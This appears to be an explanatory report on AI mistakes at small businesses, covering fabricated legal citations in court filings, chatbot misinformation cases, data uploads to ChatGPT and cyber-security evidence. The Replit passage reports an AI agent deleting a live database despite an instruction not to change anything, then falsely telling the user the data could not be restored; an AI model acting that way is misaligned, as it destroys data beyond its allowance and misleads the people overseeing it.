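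Most of the people who filed these documents had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database's own file on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The worldwide split was similar in April, when *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 803 self-represented people, 509 lawyers and 16 judges.

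American federal courts generally require a company to have a lawyer, so the self-represented litigants are mostly individuals, perhaps including some sole traders. British tribunals are more relevant to a firm like the lettings agency, because an employer can defend a claim there without a lawyer. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of suspected and confirmed British cases, which reached 100 in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), reported that this year's British cases mostly involved people without legal qualifications representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

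A case can appear in the database without anyone having been punished. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as leading to a professional sanction. An overlapping group of 158 entries listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

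Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. In late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from Robert's total leaves 944 from earlier years. So about 25% of those earlier cases entered the database after late December, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The earlier rise may also be overstated, because Charlotin was searching for rulings much harder in late 2025 than anyone had in 2024.

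Cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings are a tiny share of all litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or one in about 41,000. Clio, which sells AI and other software to law firms, counts every lawsuit, whether or not anyone used AI. If AI had been used in only 1% of those lawsuits, the rate among them would be one in about 420.

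The share of lawsuits drafted with AI is unknown, but it is now probably far above 1% in some courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He offers an automated citation checker, so he has no commercial reason to play the problem down.

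### Whether small practices fail more often

Charlotin's database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked it up on firms' websites and in industry directories for 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total is 129 firms.

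| Lawyers at the firm | Number on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 to 25 | 51 |
| 26 to 100 | 4 |
| 101 to 700 | 5 |
| More than 1,000 | 2 |
| Government office | 2 |

Practices with up to 25 lawyers make up 90% of the list. Whether they are overrepresented depends on their share of all court filings.

Leaving out the two government offices, the list has 116 small practices and 11 larger firms. If small practices produce a share s of all filings by private lawyers, their rate relative to larger firms is

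(116 ÷ 11) ÷ (s ÷ (1 − s))

If private lawyers made 100,000 filings and small practices made 75% of them, the small practices would have 116 incidents in 75,000 filings, or 1.5 per thousand. Larger firms would have 11 in 25,000, or 0.44 per thousand, so the small practices' rate would be about 3.5 times as high.

| Small practices' share of filings | Their rate relative to larger firms |
|---|---|
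| 60% | 7.0 times |
| 75% | 3.5 times |
| 90% | 1.2 times |
| 91% | Equal |

Nobody appears to have counted American court filings by firm size. The nearest substitute is the number of lawyers by firm size. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* (2019) used a survey of 93,200 lawyers and reported that 21% of the state's active lawyers worked alone and 37% worked in law firms. Of those in law firms, 42% were in firms of 2 to 10 lawyers and 21% in firms of 11 to 50.

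Practices of up to 10 lawyers had 63% of the lawyers in private practice, and practices of up to 50 had 76%, so the share for practices of up to 25 lies between those figures. If court filings nationwide were divided in the same way, the rate for small practices would be 3.3 to 6.2 times the rate for larger firms.

The real ratio may be lower, because large firms employ many lawyers who negotiate deals and never go to court. However, a survey of people closer to court work suggests a higher ratio. In the Duke Bolch Judicial Institute's *Survey of Members of Seven National Bar Organizations* (2019), 55% of the 503 respondents worked alone or in firms of up to 25 lawyers. If all the others worked at larger firms, the ratio would be nearly nine. But the survey probably has too few ordinary solo lawyers, because over a quarter of the respondents belonged to the American College of Trial Lawyers,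 which admits members by invitation.

Because only 11 larger firms are on the list, chance alone could also put the ratio anywhere from about 2 to 7, assuming a 75% share of filings. Repeat offenders affect the ratio less. Five lawyers, all solo or at small practices, account for 12 incidents, including one who had four in 30 days. If the table counts each incident separately, counting each lawyer once would lower the ratio only from 3.5 to 3.3.

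On these figures, small practices probably do appear on the list more often than their share of filings would predict. That still doesn't prove they are worse at checking. In the terms of the simple model, the number of incidents that reach the list is

N × e × (1 − d) × p

Here N is the number of filings written with AI, e and d are again the error rate and the catch rate, and p is the chance that a missed error is discovered and appears in a ruling. Small practices could have more incidents because of any of these four factors. If they use AI in 1.5 times as large a share of their filings as larger firms do, and their missed errors are 1.5 times as likely to come to light, the 3.5 falls to about 1.6.

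There are reasons to think p differs. In Pfefferkorn's sample, the lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. A solo lawyer who sues a company will often face a large defence firm that can afford to look up every citation. As an example of what such a firm may spend, Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that after a self-represented man cited invented cases and made other filings in bad faith, Arnold & Porter sought over $210,000 for the hours its lawyers had spent dealing with them. The judge awarded more than $66,000. An invented case is more likely to go unnoticed when two solo lawyers oppose each other.

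A large firm may also have someone who notices the mistake first and withdraws the document. If the judge doesn't mention the mistake, the case never reaches the database.

Small practices may also lack sources to check against. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's summary, they said federal cases were hard to find through their limited research subscription. A private lawyer who takes on public defence work told Cheong and colleagues, "I don't have a Westlaw subscription just because I can't afford it", referring to one of the two main American legal databases. Liu and colleagues tested AI on citation checking and found that missing records also make an AI checker less reliable.

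A subscription and a legal department aren't enough to prevent invented citations. Pfefferkorn's list includes K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with over 1,000 lawyers, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions invented citations from prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. In Britain, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search.

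A Delaware case decided in November 2026, *Leiske v. Kidd*, is a warning to firms that rely on a written policy. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer's firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and that he chaired its AI subcommittee. His brief cited real cases but quoted words that weren't in them. When he learned of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm. One failure doesn't prove that the training was useless, since any filings it improved would not appear in rulings like this one. But he would have caught the problem if he had opened the cases he cited, and having a policy did not ensure that he did.

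### An opponent and a judge who check

An invented legal citation is unusually easy to expose. Citations have a standard form, so anyone with access to a legal database can look one up in a minute or two. The opposing side benefits from finding a fake, the judge has to decide whether to rely on the citation, and the ruling is usually public.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York mortgage case in which the plaintiff's lawyer noticed that the defendant's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. The defendant's side called them formatting errors and then cited more, until its appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. If no opponent had checked the brief, the first six might have gone unnoticed, and nobody would have had a reason to examine the rest.

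Even with these advantages, courts miss some errors. A law librarian who read many of the rulings for the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that they include only cases where someone was caught and the court reported it.

Most of the lettings agency's AI output gets far less scrutiny than court filings do. A tenant who receives a wrong rent increase letter has a reason to check it and might take it to an advice service. But the tax authority may never check the VAT on the plumber's bill, and no outsider will tell the owner that an AI tool's advice to cut fees was bad. Errors in this kind of work could be as common as in the worst court filings without anyone knowing.

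Businesses can also cheaply reduce the risk seen in the court cases by looking up each citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a tool for this on CourtListener, the American case database that Liu and colleagues used. The user types in a citation, and the tool opens the case if it can find it. Hicks works for the non-profit that runs CourtListener, but the tool is free. Looking up 20 citations at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, a small effort compared with a median penalty of $3,000.

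The tool confirms only that a case exists. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir counted (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A person has to open the authority and read the relevant part to catch this kind of error, which may be becoming more common as models invent fewer cases. An American appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

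Demir's own experiment shows how a model can end up citing the wrong authority. It used 5,314 passages in which an American court cites an earlier case. Demir removed the description of what the earlier case had decided, and models had to pick the right one from a list. In 1,670 of the questions, the list didn't include the right description, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six chatbot models, mostly small and inexpensive, still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those questions.

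A chatbot might do the same with the agency's VAT question. If the page it finds covers repairs that the agency commissioned, but the landlord hired the plumber, the chatbot may apply the closest rule instead of reporting that none fits. Demir roughly halved one model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second, different type of model agreed, but this also sent more questions to a person for review.

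Businesses that pay for a specialist product still need to check its output. Among the 117 American entries in which Vaquill found a named tool and a lawyer at fault, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw or CoCounsel. The figures don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with each, and most entries in the database don't identify the tool.

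### When the client pays for the lawyer's mistake

A small business can also lose money because its lawyer didn't check AI output. The largest American penalty for lawyers in Vaquill's count, $110,204, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's dispute over an Oregon winery. In orders issued in December 2025 and March 2026, the court penalized the plaintiff's lawyers for filings that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations. It also permanently dismissed the plaintiff's claims, according to the newsletter The Small Firm Brief. The lawyers had made matters worse by deleting the fake cases but keeping the statements of law that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up.

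A client can't easily check a brief, but can ask the lawyer in writing whether somebody has opened and read every case it cites. Asking may remind a busy solo lawyer to do it.

In November 2025, a British Columbia tribunal dealt with a lower-stakes small claims case, *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner*, in which a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". No such law exists, and the tribunal refused to consider it, according to Charlotin. The province publishes its laws online, so a search for the title would have shown that the Act did not exist.

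Admitting an error early seems to help once it has reached the court. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the mistake suffered serious consequences much less often. Honesty may not account for the whole difference, because lawyers with more to hide may be less willing to admit a mistake. But in *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

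In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. For a lawyer who works alone, losing six months of appeals could cost far more than the fine.

If the property manager at the lettings agency finds that a rent increase letter she has already sent was invalid, she should tell the landlord and the tenant at once and send a correct notice. She should also check the other letters she wrote with the same AI tool.

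### Chatbots that misinformed customers and businesses

Outside the courts, nobody keeps a comparable record. AI failures become public mainly because a customer complains, a journalist investigates or the law requires disclosure. An airline or a city government is more newsworthy than a six-person firm, so large organisations dominate the news reports, just as small practices dominate Pfefferkorn's list. A thousand small firms could each lose £400 to a wrong answer about VAT, a total of £400,000, without any press coverage.

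The Air Canada case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled in February 2024 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal said the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind English courts, but a small firm would be unwise to rely on the same argument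 there.

The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read that page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. So a link doesn't protect a firm if the chatbot's answer is wrong, and experiments suggest that most people won't open it.

A cheap control would have been to have the chatbot send refund questions to the policy page or a member of staff instead of answering them. A firm can also ask its chatbot the ten most common questions about money once a month and compare the answers with its published terms. For the lettings agency, these would include questions about the management fee, the deposit amount and the notice period. The test takes perhaps half an hour and would probably have revealed Air Canada's error if the chatbot gave the same answer every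 time.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer small business owners' questions about running a business. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that users had received answers saying that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in New York.

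Owners had good reason to trust this chatbot because it was on the city's own website. The experiments suggest that the page's warning that answers might be wrong would have done little by itself. Owners could have protected their businesses by checking the official page on tips or cash payments before changing anything. The city could have had its lawyers write 50 common questions with known answers and tested the chatbot on them before launch. Britain's government did much more testing before releasing GOV.UK Chat, a newer system.

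Journalists found the errors by asking questions, so their story isn't evidence that any business followed the advice. If a restaurant did take its waiters' tips because of the advice, the owner may never have told anyone where the idea came from.

### Uploaded records and a deleted database

The case of the Australian contractor who gave health records to an AI system matches the details of a breach that the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority announced in October 2025. A former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT in March 2025. The file came from a programme for people whose homes had flooded, and the authority estimated that the breach might affect up to 3,000 of them. It had found no evidence that the information had become public, but it still had to investigate what the file contained and contact the people in it.

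Deleting the columns with names, contact details and health information before the upload might have been enough, if the contractor's task didn't need them. This takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet, but someone has to remember to do it, so limiting the contractor's access would have been more reliable. When the lettings agency hires someone to tidy up its records, the owner can export only the columns the job requires and name the AI tool the contractor may use.

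In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain descriptions. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

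Lemkin had given a clear instruction, but nothing in the system enforced it. The agent could still delete live data, so his only protection was that it would probably follow the instruction. He also noticed the loss quickly and doubted the agent's account of it. An owner with less software experience might have believed that the records were gone.

Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the service would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one. This kind of control suits a small firm because it works even if the owner doesn't know about it. Before connecting an agent to anything important, an owner can ask the supplier whether the agent works on a copy and whether there is a backup the agent can't reach. The owner should also test that backup by restoring it once, since an untested backup may be empty.

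A backup can't undo everything an agent does, such as sending the email in which the North Carolina landlord's AI assistant agreed to a late rent payment. The landlord needed a rule that the assistant could draft replies about unpaid rent but not send them. Somebody at the office would then have had to read each draft, and could easily have spotted this mistake because the landlord knew that nobody had agreed to wait for the money.

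## Data on breaches, insurance claims and staff training

Individual incidents can't show how common data losses are or which precautions prevent them. Better figures exist for ordinary cyber security, and official advice on AI is based heavily on it. Researchers have measured the results of three precautions a small firm could take: getting a basic security certificate, using multi-factor login and training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

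### Breaches by size of firm

In Britain, 43% of businesses with employees noticed at least one cyber breach or attack in a year, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, excluding sole traders, between August and December 2025.

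| Firm size | Noticed a breach or attack | Victim of cyber crime | Gave staff cyber security training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 42% | 17% | 14% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 46% | 24% | 33% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 65% | 41% | 54% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% | 84% |

Most of these incidents did little damage. The first column includes failed attacks, such as a fraudulent email that nobody acted on. Of the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing, in which attackers use fake emails or websites to try to get passwords or other information. The median cost of a firm's most disruptive incident was £0, but for micro and small firms, one in twenty of these incidents cost £4,000 or more.

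Large firms probably report more attacks partly because criminals target them more. These firms have more money, more inboxes and better-known names to imitate. In the survey, 47% of large businesses said someone had impersonated the firm or its staff online, compared with 12% of all businesses.

Large firms are better at noticing attacks. Nine in ten use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity, compared with about half of all businesses. At micro businesses, the owner or another senior manager is usually in charge of cyber security, and only 3% give the job to someone in an IT role. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that smaller firms may identify and report fewer of their breaches.

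If large firms noticed an attack in 95% of the years when they had one, and micro firms in only 60%, the true attack rates would be about 73% and 70%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from differences in detection and how much from differences in actual attacks.

Large firms are only about 1.6 times as likely as micro firms to report an attack, even though a firm with 250 employees has 50 times as many inboxes as a firm with five. The figures therefore do not show that small firms are safer for their size.

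The latest survey also included questions about AI for the first time. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, while another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Of these two groups combined, 24% had security practices to manage AI risks, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no such plans.

The 24% figure includes firms that are only considering AI and have little to manage yet, so it may understate how prepared AI users are. If every firm with such practices was already using AI, about 35% of users would have them. Both figures rely on firms' own descriptions of what they do. The survey also has no separate breach category for confidential data that staff put into an AI tool, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

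### Confidential data in AI prompts

Most measurements of confidential data entered into AI tools come from companies that sell software to detect it. The software typically runs in the browser or on the employee's computer and checks what people paste or upload. It looks for patterns such as card numbers, customer records, program code or the word "confidential".

The software monitors only people whose employers bought it. These employers tend to be large enough to have security staff, so a six-person lettings agency is unlikely to be among them. They may also have bought the software because they already suspected a problem. The software can miss AI use on personal phones, which is where an employee with something to hide is most likely to use AI.

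Each seller decides which data is sensitive and what to count, such as prompts or staff. Suppose five of the agency's six people each paste one tenant's name into a chatbot in a month when the firm sends 200 prompts. The seller could report that 2.5% of prompts contained personal data or that 83% of staff had exposed it. Both figures would be correct, but a company that sells monitoring has a reason to prefer the second.

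Neither figure measures harm. The software may not distinguish between a tenant's name typed into a business account, under a contract that forbids training on customer data, and one typed into a free account. The tenant usually suffers only if something else happens, such as a breach at the AI provider or a stranger getting into the employee's account. The firm can have costs even if none of that happens, as the New South Wales authority did after its contractor uploaded data to ChatGPT.

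An independent count at small firms would be more useful, but none seems to exist.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is the British government's basic security certificate. To earn it, a firm has to set up firewalls, configure its devices securely, limit what each user can access, protect against malicious software and install updates promptly. For the standard certificate, the firm assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

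Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations that held the same policy without it. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) takes this figure, based on 2022 claims, from the NCSC. Anne W later wrote for the NCSC, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim. She attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate, but gives no method or number of claims.

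Comparing holders of the same policy avoids the problem that different policies cover different losses, but it doesn't make certified and uncertified firms alike. Firms choose whether to apply for certification, and at the end of February 2024 just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations had a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The few that apply may well have been more careful to begin with.

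Suppose careful firms make one claim per thousand firms each year and careless firms make six, whether or not they are certified. If all certified firms are careful but only a fifth of uncertified firms are, the uncertified group will make five claims per thousand. Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims even though certification had no effect.

Pye Tait Consulting's own survey gives reason to suspect something like this. Current and former certificate holders thought it highly likely they would have put the controls in place anyway. They also rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, although some of that concern may have come from going through certification.

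The controls themselves probably reduce risk. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses an attacker could exploit over the internet. Closing a weakness doesn't necessarily prevent a loss, but it is one way the scheme could work. The real effect on claims could be large but still well below 80%.

A better test would track claims at the same firms before and after certification, and at similar firms that applied later. Asking owners whether they have had fewer incidents won't answer the question. When Pye Tait Consulting asked this of organisations that use the scheme to manage supplier risks, 8% had noticed a reduction and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

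A small firm can get Cyber Essentials certification with outside help. Kirbys Solicitors, a Yorkshire law firm with fewer than 50 staff, asked its IT supplier to explain the technical language and found the process straightforward. It now uses multi-factor login for remote work and emails bank details only if they are encrypted. A firm can also adopt the controls without the certificate. In the breaches survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, but only 5% said they held Cyber Essentials.

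### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login, such as a password plus a code from a phone app, has the strongest measured result of the three. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99.22%. They work at Microsoft, which sells the login system they studied.

The data came from business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand and found 1,525 takeovers among accounts with multi-factor login and 15,195 among those without. Meyer and colleagues then estimated how many takeovers the reviews had missed and calculated takeover rates of 0.0079% with multi-factor login and 1.0071% without.

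The size of the effect depends heavily on that second step. The rates imply that the two groups of accounts were about the same size, so the takeovers found by hand show a reduction of only about 90%, which is still large. The rest of the reduction comes from the estimate that reviewers found about 2.6% of all takeovers among accounts with multi-factor login, but only about 0.2% among accounts without it.

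Firms that turn on multi-factor login may also be more careful in other ways, as may firms with Cyber Essentials. A second result from Meyer and colleagues is less affected by this because it covers only accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Attackers tried to use the leaked passwords on 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login, and the second step stopped 98.6% of these attempts.

If the lettings agency's six accounts faced the average risk, the chance of losing at least one over those five months would fall from about 6% to 0.05%. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of the leaked-password cases, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's phone app. The app is therefore the better choice, but text-message codes are still far safer than a password alone.

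Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing attacks, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) notes that criminals can get around multi-factor login through phishing or by hijacking a session, which means taking over a login that the user has already completed. A current study might therefore find a smaller benefit than Microsoft did in 2022.

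In the latest breaches survey, 43% of micro businesses required multi-factor login, up from 35% a year earlier. The share among large firms was 90%.

### Phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The trial covered 19,789 employees, who received one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. Those who clicked were randomly shown either one of four kinds of lesson or only an error page.

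Employees in the training groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than those in the untrained group. The email's content mattered much more. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Suppose each of the lettings agency's six people has a 10% chance of clicking on a particular fake email. The criminal needs only one of them to click, and the chance of that is 47%. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, the chance of at least one click falls to about 41%, which leaves the agency in much the same position.

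The result was weak partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than people who started one and didn't finish, but Ho and colleagues caution that those who finish may be more diligent anyway. People who completed more of the simpler lessons, each a page of text, were more likely to click later, but only people who keep clicking are given several lessons.

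The organisation also required annual general security training. Employees who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date.

Other studies disagree on whether anti-phishing training helps a little, does nothing or backfires. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Staff who were offered training after clicking on a phishing email later fell for phishing more often than staff who weren't. In a smaller study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and colleagues found a small benefit, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who only received an email warning of consequences did equally well. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis conclude that training is ineffective.

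Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap existed because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, they estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

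They suggest that a click with no bad consequences may make people bolder. But everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the effects of the two. Lessons that explained how the email had played on people's emotions, or urged them to report such messages, largely removed the increase.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees for a year, reports the most favourable recent result. Their susceptibility to phishing fell by 52% within six to eight months of regular fake emails and immediate feedback. But a fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with untrained staff, because click rates also depend on which fake email is sent. In San Diego, switching from the holiday email to the password email would have cut clicks by 94% without any training.

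Ho and colleagues also describe a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The study has the advantage of measuring real incidents rather than clicks on fake emails. But organisations that spend more on training probably spend more on other protection too.

Ho and colleagues think technical measures, such as password managers and multi-factor login with a physical device, are likely to be a better investment for a firm with little money. Password managers fill in a password only on the correct website, which can help when an employee doesn't notice that a web address is slightly wrong.

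### What carries over to AI

Multi-factor login protects an AI account in the same way as an email account. If a criminal has the property manager's chatbot password, the second step can still keep them out of her saved conversations and any tenants' details in them. It works even when staff are busy or paid no attention in training. It does not protect data she pastes in herself, or stop a hidden instruction from reaching an agent after she has logged in.

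Access limits also work without anyone having to remember them, whether a person or an agent is using the account. The insurance data don't show how much access limits contribute, because Cyber Essentials combines them with four other controls, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. Someone still has to set the limits correctly and update them when a person changes jobs.

The Australian and New Zealand guide to AI advises businesses to "train and remind staff", which depends on staff remembering the rule when they need it. The property manager has to think of it while she is pasting a tenant's file, probably with the tenant waiting for a reply. The phishing results are a reason to expect little from a yearly talk.

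An upload rule could work better than phishing training because a tenant's file that mentions a hospital stay is easier to recognise than an email designed to deceive. "No medical details in the chatbot" is also simpler than a list of clues to a fake email. But staff who break the upload rule usually get no sign that anything went wrong, whereas those who click on a test phishing email find out immediately.

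The agency can rely less on staff remembering some rules. Its software could export a tenant's payment history without the name or notes field, so that the property manager has a safe file to paste. The owner can also pay for a business account and have the IT supplier set it as everyone's browser homepage. Staff could still use a personal account, but that would take extra effort.

No published study seems to have measured whether these AI-specific precautions reduce losses at small firms:

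| Precaution | What it depends on | What a study could count |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on what staff may not upload | Staff remembering it each time | Prompts containing forbidden details |
| Replacing names before uploading | Staff remembering, unless the export does it | People still identifiable from the text |
| Approved business account | Staff using it instead of their own | Work done on personal accounts |
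| List of approved AI tools | Staff knowing the list and the owner updating it | Unapproved tools in use |
| Limits on what an agent can open | Correct settings | Records the agent could reach but didn't need |
| Approval before an agent acts | Someone reading each request | Planted errors that get approved |

The outcomes in the last column are easier to measure than losses, which may be too rare to compare across a few dozen small firms. An IT supplier with 60 small clients could run a useful trial at little cost. It could randomly choose 30 to move to business accounts first, then compare how many people in each group still use personal accounts for work three months later.
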